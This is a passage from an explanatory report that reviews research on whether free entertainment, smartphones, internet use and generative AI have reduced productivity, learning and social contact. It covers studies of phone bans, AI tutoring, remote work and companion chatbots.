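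Platforms hire some researchers who would otherwise have improved ordinary products. By Rachel's formulas, this diverts only about 4% of research labour, and in the long run it lowers the level of technology but not its growth rate. The permanent slowdown in growth comes from the continuing fall in working hours.

Rachel starts the simulation in 1950, when television was spreading in the United States, and finds that free entertainment could explain about half of the slowdown in TFP growth since then, or 0.8 percentage points. The platforms account for less than 1% of the simulated economy, but they can have such a large effect because any number of people can watch the same programme once somebody has made it.

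The result depends heavily on the value of ζ. Rachel chose it to reproduce the whole long-run fall in working hours, about 0.4% a year across countries, so the model attributes all of that fall to entertainment. But hours were falling before television, and Rachel cites an estimate that leisure technology explains only about 7% of the change in how people used their time between 1900 and 1950. People may also work less because they have become richer. If entertainment caused half of the fall in hours, its effect on TFP growth in the model would be about 0.4 points instead of 0.8. The model also predicts that research shrank as a share of the economy, but Rachel acknowledges that it has grown.

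Rachel's conclusions changed as the work developed. In a 2019 summary, also called *Leisure-enhancing technological change*, Rachel described the leisure economy as a development of the past couple of decades and estimated that it had taken nearly a full percentage point off TFP growth and more than a point off real interest rates. In that version, steady growth required platforms to become ever more efficient at producing advertising as they grew, and Rachel doubted that this could continue forever. In a March 2022 draft, Rachel attributed between a third and a half of the TFP slowdown to free entertainment and wrote that it left societies "persistently worse-off". That claim is no longer in the abstract of the November 2022 version.

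The model shows how evening entertainment could affect output per hour, but it offers little support for Klein's argument about the internet. It leaves out distraction at work, and its slowdown begins with television, decades before most people went online. A gradual effect since 1950 also can't explain why productivity growth rose in 1995 and fell after 2004.

### Time saved with AI in South Korea

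AI could encourage leisure by helping people finish work sooner. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports on a Bank of Korea survey of 5,512 South Korean workers from May and June 2025. Just over 37% had used generative AI for work in the previous week. These users estimated that it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, which comes to 1.4% across all workers. About half of the users saved little or no time.

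The survey also asked users to rate their output with AI, counting their output before they had it as 100. Those who saved more time did not report producing more. The correlation between the two was 0.008, which means almost no relationship. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job. They think many employees have a fixed amount of work to do, so those who finish early have little reason to ask for more.

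This is plausible, but the figures don't fully establish it. AI could have raised output even with a correlation near zero. For example, the correlation would be zero if every user had produced 5% more regardless of the time they saved. Errors in people's guesses about their own output would make any real relationship look weaker. The increase in leisure also looks too small to account for most of the saving. If users had been actively working for 90% of their paid hours and those hours hadn't changed, a 3.8% cut in working time would have raised the leisure share by about 3.4 percentage points. Some of the time may have gone into shorter days, or respondents may have answered inconsistently. In the Danish research mentioned earlier, people put most of the time they saved into other work.

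If Suh and Oh are right, AI does part of these employees' work rather than distracting them, and they rest while their employers get the same output for the same paid hours. Labour productivity doesn't rise, but the workers are better off, and those who saved more time reported greater job satisfaction. The gain would appear in the statistics if employers later asked for more work or paid for fewer hours. Time lost to distraction is harder to recover, because somebody first has to persuade people to give up the entertainment. The survey predates widespread use of AI agents, so the time at stake has probably grown.

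### AI-generated music

Klein feared that AI would mainly produce entertainment. Music offers an early test, because AI can now write and perform a song in moments. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Yet AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically an attempt to collect royalties without real listeners. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be less than half a percent of all streams.

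Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, which must hold the figure down. It also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits from concern about AI music. Poor quality is probably not the main reason people stream so little AI music, since 97% of people in a survey for Deezer couldn't tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. Many listeners also have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data show that 57% of people do.

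The gap between uploads and streams shows why the amount of AI entertainment is a poor guide to how much time people spend on it. In Rachel's model, people spread their leisure equally across all available free products, so doubling the number of products would make leisure about 26% more enjoyable. But Deezer's users have received millions of extra tracks and mostly ignored them. When they do play one, it usually replaces another song, and an employee listening to AI music is no more distracted than one listening to a human band.

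AI would draw people away from work only if it made entertainment better, as game designers did for the young men in the diaries. AI that made games or videos to suit each person would compete with work more directly than music does, since people often listen to music while doing something else. Deezer's figures on music therefore can't rule out that AI will draw people away from work, and they are little help in estimating how much time people would spend on such games or videos.

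## Learning, practice and the capacity to concentrate

A worker who stops watching videos at her desk can produce more the same afternoon, but if watching them throughout university meant she learned less, she may produce less for decades. Technology could cause such lasting losses by weakening people's concentration, as Nixon described, or by leading them to learn and practise less, as Klein feared would happen if they handed their reading and drafting to a machine.

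Such a loss would spread slowly through an economy. Suppose people work for 40 years, newcomers replace a fortieth of the workforce each year, and a new habit makes every newcomer 4% less productive than they would otherwise be. Output per hour would be 0.1% lower after one year, 1% lower after ten and 4% lower after forty. If the habit then disappeared, the last affected workers would retire forty years later. Growth would be about 0.1 percentage points a year lower while the loss built up, far too little to explain the fall of about 1.5 points after 2004. A loss that also affected people already at work could build up faster.

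Workplace trials that last a few weeks would miss most of any effects on learning and concentration. An employee who gives a task to AI saves time immediately, but the skill she would have gained by doing it herself would have helped her only later, after the trial had ended. Better evidence comes from tests of attention, students' records, and experiments that measure what people can do once the technology is taken away.

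### Two weeks without mobile internet

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to let an app block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online with a computer. The researchers randomly chose about half to start at once. The others kept their mobile internet for the first two weeks, as a control group, and then had their own block.

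Everyone took a dull five-minute test three times. Participants saw pictures of cities and mountains and had to press a key for every city but not for the mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures. The first group's accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 while its mobile internet was blocked, and the waiting group's fell from 2.85 to 2.81 over the same period. When the waiting group's mobile internet was blocked in turn, its score rose to 3.00. The researchers say the gain is about as large as ten years of age-related decline on the same test.

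Many people get better at their jobs between 35 and 45, even though their scores on this test decline over those ten years. The experiment didn't measure anyone's work, so it can't show how much more a person would produce with the extra attention.

There are also reasons to doubt the size of the gain. Only 266 people set up the block, and only 119 kept it running for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main analysis includes people who didn't comply, which avoids comparing only the most disciplined participants with everyone else. But the gain was almost as large in that analysis (0.23 standard deviations) as among the people who did comply (0.26). Castelo and colleagues suggest that cutting back on mobile internet may be enough to produce the gain. Or some participants may have tried harder on the later test because they expected to do better. They knew the study was about the effects of smartphones,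 and 83% of them had wanted to use their phones less.

If the result is right, it is partly reassuring about Nixon's lasting channel, because adults whose attention improves within two weeks have not suffered permanent damage, though the loss may last as long as they keep the habit. The first group still scored 2.85 two weeks after its internet came back, but its members were still using their phones less than before, so this doesn't show whether the benefit would outlast a return to old habits.

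### App use, grades and first wages

Barwick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence*, linked the phone records of 6,430 students at a Chinese university to their grades and, for those who found jobs, their first wages. Students who are already struggling may turn to their phones, so comparing heavy and light users would be misleading. The researchers instead used two outside events. In 2019, the Chinese government limited online gaming by people under 18, which reduced app use among students who had many younger friends to play with. In September 2020, the popular game *Genshin Impact* came out, which affected students who had been heavy users before university more than others.

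In this study, about three and a half extra hours of app use a day (one standard deviation) lowered a student's grades by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. It also lowered first wages by 2.3%. According to location data from the phones, students who used apps more spent less time in study halls and more often arrived late for lectures or missed them. Lost study time could therefore explain much of the harm without any change in their ability to concentrate.

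The university assigned roommates at random, so the researchers could also measure the effect of roommates' phone use. When roommates' app use rose by one standard deviation, a student's grades fell by 0.23 standard deviations and their first wage by 0.9%. Students copied their roommates' app use to some extent, but the roommates also disturbed their work or stopped studying with them. Someone who plays a game in a shared room, like someone who sends an unnecessary email, has little reason to consider the harm to others.

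These are some of the most direct estimates of how phones affect later earnings, and the effect on wages is modest. If every new graduate were 2.3% less productive, annual growth in the forty-year example would fall by less than 0.06 percentage points. A productivity loss of that size would require every student to add three and a half hours of app use a day, but the average student in the study used apps for only about three hours a day.

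First wages are also an imperfect measure of productivity. Heavier users applied for fewer jobs, so they may have earned less partly because they searched less. If employers use grades to rank applicants, a fall in everybody's grades would not lower everybody's pay. On the other hand, a small difference in skill at 22 could grow if more skilled people get better jobs that also teach them more.

### Phone bans in class

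Taking away students' phones during lectures raised their grades slightly in a trial with nearly 17,000 students at 10 Indian colleges. The researchers, Alp Sungu, Pradeep Kumar Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen, randomly chose some groups of students to put their phones in a box at the start of each lecture, as Wharton Magazine's *Can Classroom Cell Phone Bans Boost Grades* describes. Grades rose by an average of 0.086 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025). Observers who made spot checks thought the students without phones looked more distracted, perhaps because they missed checking their phones.

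A much larger American study, *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), found almost no effect on learning. It compared schools that began locking students' phones in magnetic pouches with similar schools that did not. The pouches clearly reduced phone use. Teachers estimated that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. But average test scores barely changed over the next three years, and the results rule out an average gain of more than about 0.008 standard deviations. High schools gained about 0.024 standard deviations, mostly in mathematics, while middle schools lost about half as much. Students did not report paying more attention in class.

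Most of these schools already had some rules about phones, so the study measures the benefit of a strict rule over a weaker one. This may partly explain the difference from India. Students without phones also don't necessarily pay more attention to the teacher, since they can talk to their neighbours or watch videos on school laptops. Suspensions rose by about 16% in the year that schools introduced the pouches.

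Other results are mixed. In their review of earlier research, Allcott and colleagues cite better test scores after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, but no academic effect in Sweden and no measurable effect on scores in Chile. In *From Distraction to Dedication* (2025), Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell tested an app that rewards American university students for leaving their phones alone in class. The students focused better and attended more often, but they studied less outside class, and their grades improved so little that it could have been chance. In a study described in LSE's *We shouldn't ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens* (2025), older teenagers learned more when teachers built phones into the lesson.

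The bans change only a few hours of a student's day, whereas the Chinese study covered evenings and nights as well. Both sets of results could be right if phones do more harm by replacing homework and sleep than by interrupting lessons.

### Testing people after the AI is gone

AI can reduce learning without distracting anyone. A trainee who asks it to write a program may concentrate throughout and finish sooner, but she gets less practice at working out what the program should do and why it fails.

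In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes. Students who had received hints did about as well as the books-and-notes group, so the hint-giving version had not taught them measurably more mathematics, despite more than doubling their practice scores.

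Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. The AI users were not faster by a statistically significant amount, according to the summary in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026). People who asked the AI to explain ideas, or adapted its suggestions themselves, learned more than those who handed over the work. But the programmers chose how to use the tool, so the more engaged ones may have learned more anyway.

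Both experiments tested people soon after they first saw new material. They show that people learned less, but they are not evidence that experienced workers lost existing skills.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found the opposite effect with students at Texas A&M University. They asked 179 students, mostly in engineering, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use textbooks, videos, friends or anything else except a language model. In an exam where everyone could bring one page of notes, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

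Twenty students dropped out of the group without AI and nine out of the group with it, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable by the time of the exam. If the dropouts were mostly weak students, AI's true advantage was larger than 8 points, and if they were mostly strong ones, it was smaller. The gains also depended on how well students could question the AI and check its answers. Beginners who used ChatGPT with a list of topics to work through scored 45%, and those without a list scored 38%, although the evidence for this difference is weak. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

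The Turkish students and the programmers had problems to solve, and the AI could solve them. The Texas students had no assignment to give the AI; they only had to learn, and the top tenth on the exam earned a $150 bonus. Most jobs resemble the situation of the Turkish students and the programmers, because employers pay for finished work and seldom test what their employees learned from it.

Other research on AI in education is also mixed. Aouad and colleagues, who reviewed it, suggest that AI tutoring may help a great deal where students have little access to technology or human tutors, but may hold back learning elsewhere. Students seem to benefit from examples tailored to them and to learn less when they get too little hands-on practice. AI may therefore help people learn by explaining things, but harm their learning when it does their practice for them.

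### When more assistance lowers long-run output

Aouad and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when lost practice would outweigh AI's help. The total input to a task is

x = e + h(s, a)

where e is the worker's effort, s is her skill and a is the amount of help the AI gives. The function h combines skill and AI, and rises with both. More input produces more output, but each addition helps less than the one before. Effort is costly, so the worker stops at the point, x*, where a little more would no longer be worth the trouble. She therefore chooses

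e = x* − h(s, a), or no effort if h(s, a) is already larger than x*

Better AI lets her reach x* with less effort. Once skill and AI exceed x* by themselves, her output rises above its old level. More assistance never lowers her output if her skill stays fixed.

The model then lets skill change. Workers move up a level at a rate λ(e), which is higher when they make more effort, and slip back at a rate μ as they forget. With only two levels, beginner and skilled, the long-run share of skilled workers is

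λ(e) ÷ (λ(e) + μ)

where e is the beginners' effort. The trouble arises when AI is good enough for skilled workers to exceed x* without effort, but beginners still have to work to reach it. In that range,

average output = beginners' output + (share of skilled workers × their extra output)

More assistance leaves beginners' output unchanged because they make less effort. It widens the gap in output between skilled workers and beginners, but it also reduces the number of people who become skilled. Average output falls if the share of skilled workers shrinks by a larger percentage than the gap grows.

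Suppose beginners produce 100 units, skilled workers produce 120, and half of all workers are skilled, so the average is 110. Better AI raises skilled workers' output to 130, but beginners now practise so little that only a quarter of workers are skilled. The average falls to 107.5. If the AI keeps improving, it eventually lifts beginners above 100 without any effort from them, and the average starts to rise again.

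The loss also occurs only if skills fade quickly. If people hardly ever forget, nearly everyone eventually becomes skilled, even with little practice, so more assistance only helps. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem more with new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, than with basic ones.

The model shows that such a loss is possible, not that it is happening. The researchers prove that it could be arbitrarily large by choosing suitable functions, but they don't measure any real job. In the model, workers learn only through their own effort and AI can't teach them, though it seems to have taught the students in Texas. The main results also assume that workers ignore the effect on their future skill, but the loss can still arise when they plan ahead.

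The model also measures productivity as output per worker, not output per hour. Beginners in the example produce the same 100 units with less effort. If they used the spare time for other work, or their employer paid for fewer hours, output per hour could rise even though the model showed a loss. Aouad and colleagues say that similar losses can occur after subtracting the cost of effort, but output per hour would fall only under stricter conditions than output per worker.

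### Skills that people can afford to lose

Testing people without AI may exaggerate the harm, because most workers will still have AI. An accountant who has forgotten how to do long division loses nothing as long as her calculator works, and she can spend the practice time learning tax law instead. If AI is as reliable at programming as a calculator is at division, a low score on a quiz about a Python library may matter just as little.

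In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) accepts that notes, calculators and web searches can all support thinking, and sees the problem as handing over tasks that people need for learning or judgment. The internet is an earlier example. Adhikari cites Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, who found that people who expect to have access to information later may remember where to find it better than the information itself. That is a sensible use of memory if the source stays available. But Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching the internet can make people overestimate their own knowledge, so they may not realise when they need help.

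The calculator comparison fails when a person still has to judge or correct the result. An accountant can leave long division to a calculator but still has to notice that a small café can't owe £4 million in tax. Programmers who rely on AI similarly need to understand code and find faults in it, which were two of the skills that Shen and Tamkin tested.

A second part of Aouad and colleagues' model shows how unreliable AI can turn weak skills into lost output. Suppose AI completes a task correctly 80% of the time, a correct result is worth £100, and doing the task oneself takes effort worth £30. A worker who can't tell good results from bad ones would gain £20 on average by redoing everything, which is less than the £30 of effort, so she accepts whatever the AI produces and a fifth of her results are wrong. A skilled worker recognises the failures and redoes only those, so all of her results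 are right. She also keeps practising on the cases that the AI gets wrong, while the first worker gets no practice. In the model, this can divide a workforce into people who stay skilled and people who never become skilled.

More reliable AI would make such errors rarer. If it failed only once in a thousand tasks, checking would be pointless for most everyday work, and losing the skill would matter little. Both would still matter in jobs where a single failure can do great harm, such as designing a bridge or prescribing a dangerous drug, and in jobs where people decide what is worth doing. Employers in those fields would still need people who had learned to do the work themselves, and might have to pay for practice that no longer produced anything they could sell.

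## Time with other people

Employees learn from each other as well as from practice, for example when a senior engineer reads a trainee's code and explains what is wrong with it. If people spend time online that they would otherwise have spent together, they may lose some of this help along with the pleasure of company. Researchers call this idea social displacement. The harm depends on what people give up. An hour online reduces time with others if it replaces dinner with friends, but not if it replaces watching television alone.

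Spending less time with other people lowers well-being directly, but it lowers output per hour only if it also weakens mentoring, trust or the exchange of ideas at work. Most of the research is about loneliness and civic life, so the effect on output is less certain than the effect on well-being.

### The internet paradox

In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection, and used software to record how much they went online. *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 people in 73 of these households for their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families and keep up with fewer people. They also became lonelier and more stressed, and had more symptoms of depression. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the internet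 mainly to communicate, which usually does them good.

The effects were small. The New York Times reported at the time that each hour online per week was associated with a rise of about 1% on the depression scale and 0.4% on the loneliness scale, and a loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66. The study had no comparison group without the internet. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a teenager who later fell out with friends might have become lonelier and gone online more as a result.

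The same team surveyed the families again in February 1998. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues) compares the results for the 208 people who completed at least two of the three surveys with those of the original study.

| Change with more internet use | First 12–18 months | Over two to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Communication within the family | Fell | No overall effect |
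| Number of social contacts, nearby and distant | Fell | No overall effect |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect |
| Symptoms of depression | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Stress | Rose | Rose |

One possible reason for the change is that more of the families' friends and relatives had gone online. The number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. Early users could reach few people they knew, so time online may have taken them away from friends and family. Later users could spend some of that time writing to friends and family. Another possible reason is that the families had had longer to get used to the internet, and the follow-up can't separate the two explanations.

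The researchers then studied 446 people (406 in the published version, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, 2002) in households that had recently bought a computer or a television. They tried to run an experiment by offering free internet access to a random half of the computer buyers and $225 to the other half. Within six months, 84% of the households that got the money had gone online, compared with 94% of those that got free access, so the researchers had to compare heavier users with lighter ones instead of comparing the two groups.

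This time, people who used the internet more gained social contacts and saw slightly more of their friends and family in person, though their stress also rose a little. As households went online, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television. Outgoing people became less lonely the more they used the internet, but introverts became lonelier.

The two studies give little support to the idea that going online necessarily isolates people. They also show that early results can mislead, because a study that ended in 1997 would have suggested lasting harm. But both ended before broadband, social media and smartphones became common, so they can't rule out that later uses of the internet did more damage.

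### Broadband in Britain and Germany

*Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) uses surveys from 1997 to 2017 to compare British people who lived at different distances from their local telephone exchange. Broadband slows down quickly as the copper wire between a house and the exchange gets longer. The length of the wire made no difference to phone calls when engineers laid out the network in the 1930s, so the resulting differences in broadband speed are an accident of the network's layout.

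Before broadband took off, distance from the exchange was unrelated to changes in people's social lives. Between 2005 and 2017, living 1.8 kilometres closer lowered the likelihood of taking part in civic organisations by 4.7%. If 30 in every 100 people would otherwise have taken part, that would reduce the number to between 28 and 29. The fall was larger, 7.8%, for volunteering associations and similar groups. But Geraci and colleagues found no significant effect on how people got on with their friends or how often they went to cultural events. Fast internet seems to have weakened the ties people form through a shared cause more than ties between people who already knew each other well.

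After German reunification, the state telephone company installed optical fibre in parts of East Germany because it was then the best technology for phone calls. The fibre was incompatible with the standard form of broadband, so many households could not get broadband for years. Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, in *Surfing Alone*, compared these areas with the rest of East Germany and found no evidence that broadband reduced volunteering or visits to friends and relatives. Broadband had a positive effect on an index that combined all their measures of social life. Their estimates for individuals have wide margins of error, so the comparison could have missed a fall as small as the British one. A separate comparison of the same people over time gave more precise results and also ruled out substantial harm. Deutsche Telekom, which sells broadband, paid for part of the research.

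Geraci and colleagues suggest that the Germans and the British used the internet differently. When broadband arrived, Germans already took part in more civic life and were keener to use the internet to keep in touch and join in community affairs. The British used it more for shopping and private entertainment. This comparison is only descriptive, but it fits the American finding that outgoing people gained most. Geraci and colleagues also cite research finding that broadband in Italy at first drew people away from politics, and that social media later brought some of them back in new ways.

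None of these studies measured output. Geraci and colleagues cite research linking trust and cooperation to productivity and economic growth, so a loss of civic life could eventually affect the economy. But a parent who stops helping at a sports club doesn't necessarily become a less trusting colleague.

### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day for the average person. They also spent less time on the rest of the internet. They spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone.

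Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain, and they knew less about the news. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended, which suggests that some had been using it more out of habit than enjoyment.

The experiment is good evidence that Facebook displaced some time with other people, though each hour on Facebook displaced much less than an hour of company. It may understate the effect of social media as a whole, because each participant's friends stayed on Facebook. If they had all left together, more of them would have been free to meet. But people who leave alone may miss invitations, and people who stay after all their friends leave have nobody there to write to, so the total effect could be larger or smaller than the experiment found. The researchers did not study the effect on people's work.

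### Working at a distance

Studies of people who work together through screens give more evidence about output. In *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation* (2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav asked 602 people to work in pairs, either in the same room or by video, and think of new uses for an everyday product. Pairs in the same room had an average of 16.8 ideas, while pairs on video had 14.7, about 12% fewer. Pairs on video also had fewer ideas in a similar experiment with about 1,500 engineers at a telecommunications company in five countries.

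The researchers think the screen is the cause. People on video spent more time looking at their partner and less time looking around the room, and their thoughts seem to have wandered less. Pairs on video were at least as good at choosing their best idea as pairs in person. A company could therefore meet in person to think of ideas and discuss them by video afterwards, with little loss.

Employees who work from home may also lose touch with people outside their own team. Longqi Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration among Information Workers*, studied the emails, calls and meetings of 61,182 American employees of Microsoft in the first half of 2020. To separate the effect of remote work from the pandemic's other effects, they used employees who had already worked from home as a comparison. The share of time employees spent with people in other parts of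 the company fell by about a quarter. Employees also formed fewer new ties and kept more old ones. As with broadband in Britain, close relationships survived better than looser ones. Looser ties matter at work because people outside a team are more likely to know something the team doesn't. But the study covered only a few months and measured contact rather than output.

Lost ideas would do the most lasting harm in research. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023) examined 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century. They counted work as disruptive if later researchers cited it without also citing the older work it had drawn on. Teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place. Members of distant teams also did more of the technical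 work, such as running experiments, and were less involved in conceiving the project.

Part of this difference may reflect the kinds of projects that bring distant people together. A study that collects data in twenty hospitals needs a scattered team, and it probably wouldn't have overturned its field even with a local one. Some distant teams also couldn't have formed without cheap communication. Even if their work is less original on average, it may still add to what scientists would otherwise have discovered.

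Reduced mentoring is the clearest example of a loss that builds up slowly. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, 2023) studied software engineers at a large American company with two office buildings several blocks apart. Engineers who worked in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more comments on their code than engineers with a teammate in the other building. The advantage largely disappeared when the company closed its offices during the pandemic, which suggests that sitting together had caused it.

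Engineers also wrote fewer programs when their teammates sat nearby. The drop was largest among senior engineers, who gave much of the help. A trainee's question interrupts the senior engineer and lowers output today, but unlike an ordinary distraction, it is also how the trainee learns. A company that sends everyone home may therefore see its output per hour rise at first and suffer later, when its junior staff have learned less.

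Most of this evidence is about remote work, which is only one use of the internet. A company can have fast connections and still bring its staff together every day. Few people worked from home full-time before 2020, so the contact lost through remote work cannot explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. Scattered research teams are a more plausible explanation because they were common by 2004, but they had been spreading since long before the internet.

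The experiments also compare video calls with in-person meetings, which are often not the real alternative. If an engineer in Helsinki and another in Budapest would otherwise have exchanged letters or never worked together, the 14.7 ideas they have on video are a gain. The internet causes a loss only when it replaces an in-person meeting that people could easily have held.

### Chatbots and loneliness

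A chatbot can replace the other person as well as the room. Early research suggested this might help lonely people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily conversation with a chatbot over a week. Loneliness also fell in the control group, probably because of how the study worked, but the people who talked to the chatbot were still less lonely on most days. This is evidence of same-day relief, but a week is too short to show whether the relief lasts or whether people start to see their friends less.

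Longer trials have been less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. After 21 days, the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships with other people, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

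The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there in which 296 first-term students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. New students have an unusual need for friends, and a fellow student might become one, so the advantage of a human stranger may be smaller for other people.

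These trials suggest that chatbots are a poor substitute for company, but people who use them that way could still end up worse off. The largest early trial of this possibility was reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, how expressive the voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and saw less of other people, even after allowing for how lonely and sociable they were at the start.

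The trial did not establish that heavy use makes people lonely, although newspapers usually report the result that way. The researchers did not set how long each person talked to the chatbot, and someone having a lonely month may well talk for longer. Use averaged only about five minutes a day, which leaves plenty of time for friends. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not show what would have happened without one.

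*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Users who were more involved with their chatbots at the end of the year spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. Chatbot use may have replaced time with people, but the study measured both in the same survey, so users who had already lost touch with friends might have turned to chatbots afterwards. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey.

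The best evidence that AI displaces time with other people comes from a trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly to get things done. It blocked AI assistants in the web browsers of a random half for two weeks and of the others for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also saw others in person more often. Two weeks after the block ended, when most had gone back to AI, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

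These effects are small and self-reported, and participants knew they had given up AI. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could distort the comparison, although adjusting for this gave similar results. Participants' mood and general well-being did not measurably improve. Still, this is the only one of these trials that randomly varied whether regular users had AI at all, and it found displacement among people who were not seeking companionship from AI.

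### When AI replaces a colleague's help

In about 8% of the written answers, participants in the trial said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help that they would normally have got from AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. So AI does replace some help from other people, although most participants did not mention this. Time spent working did not change significantly when people gave up AI, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure what participants produced in that time, so participants may have got less done.

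An employee who asks AI for help instead of a colleague saves the colleague's time as well as her own, whereas an unnecessary email uses up the recipient's time. Suppose a question would take ten minutes of each person's time, and AI can answer it equally well in four. Asking AI then saves the company 16 minutes.

But the conversation may have been worth more than the answer. Suppose that one in twenty such conversations brings up a mistake that would have wasted a day of somebody's work, or 480 minutes. Each conversation then saves another 24 minutes on average, and the company loses a net 8 minutes whenever she asks the AI instead. If only one conversation in fifty did so, the average would be less than 10 minutes, and asking the AI would be better. The employee can't tell beforehand which conversation will matter, but she notices the six minutes she saves. Nobody has measured how often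 conversations catch such mistakes, but the rate must vary a great deal between jobs.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a colleague's contribution AI can supply. They asked 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop new product ideas in one-day workshops. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs, with one person from the commercial side and one from research and development. The researchers gave AI to a random half of the individuals and a random half of the pairs.

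Without AI, the pairs wrote proposals that were 0.24 standard deviations better than those of people who worked alone. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, those who worked alone with it wrote proposals that were 0.37 standard deviations better and finished about 16% sooner. Their proposals were therefore at least as good as the pairs'. AI also supplied some of the knowledge a partner would have brought. Researchers without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups made more balanced proposals when they used it. Participants also said they felt more enthusiastic when they used AI, which suggests that working alone with it was not lonely, at least over a single day.

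If one person with AI can do the work of two, output per hour on that task roughly doubles. But a second person had added only 0.24 standard deviations to begin with, so the company got little from pairing people on this task, with or without AI. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), a laboratory experiment with 122 teams, seems to support a similar conclusion, judging only by its title. Human partners were still of some use at Procter & Gamble, because pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth. A company that needs one excellent product more than many good ones might therefore keep its teams.

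The AI in the experiment was a version of GPT-4, and current models would probably do better. The workshops could not test the effect of working this way for years. The participants were experienced professionals who could judge the AI's suggestions partly because of what they had learned from colleagues. A new employee who takes every question to an AI gets quick answers and interrupts nobody. But senior staff have fewer chances to notice what she has misunderstood, and she has fewer chances to learn what they would have asked.

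## Whether the costs were large enough to cancel the internet's gains

Interruptions, needless messages, entertainment, lost practice and lost contact can all lower output, but they could have cancelled the internet's gains only if they were large enough. The slowdown after 2004 gives one standard for judging their size, because it left American output far below where the previous decade's growth would have taken it. Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculates the gap like this:

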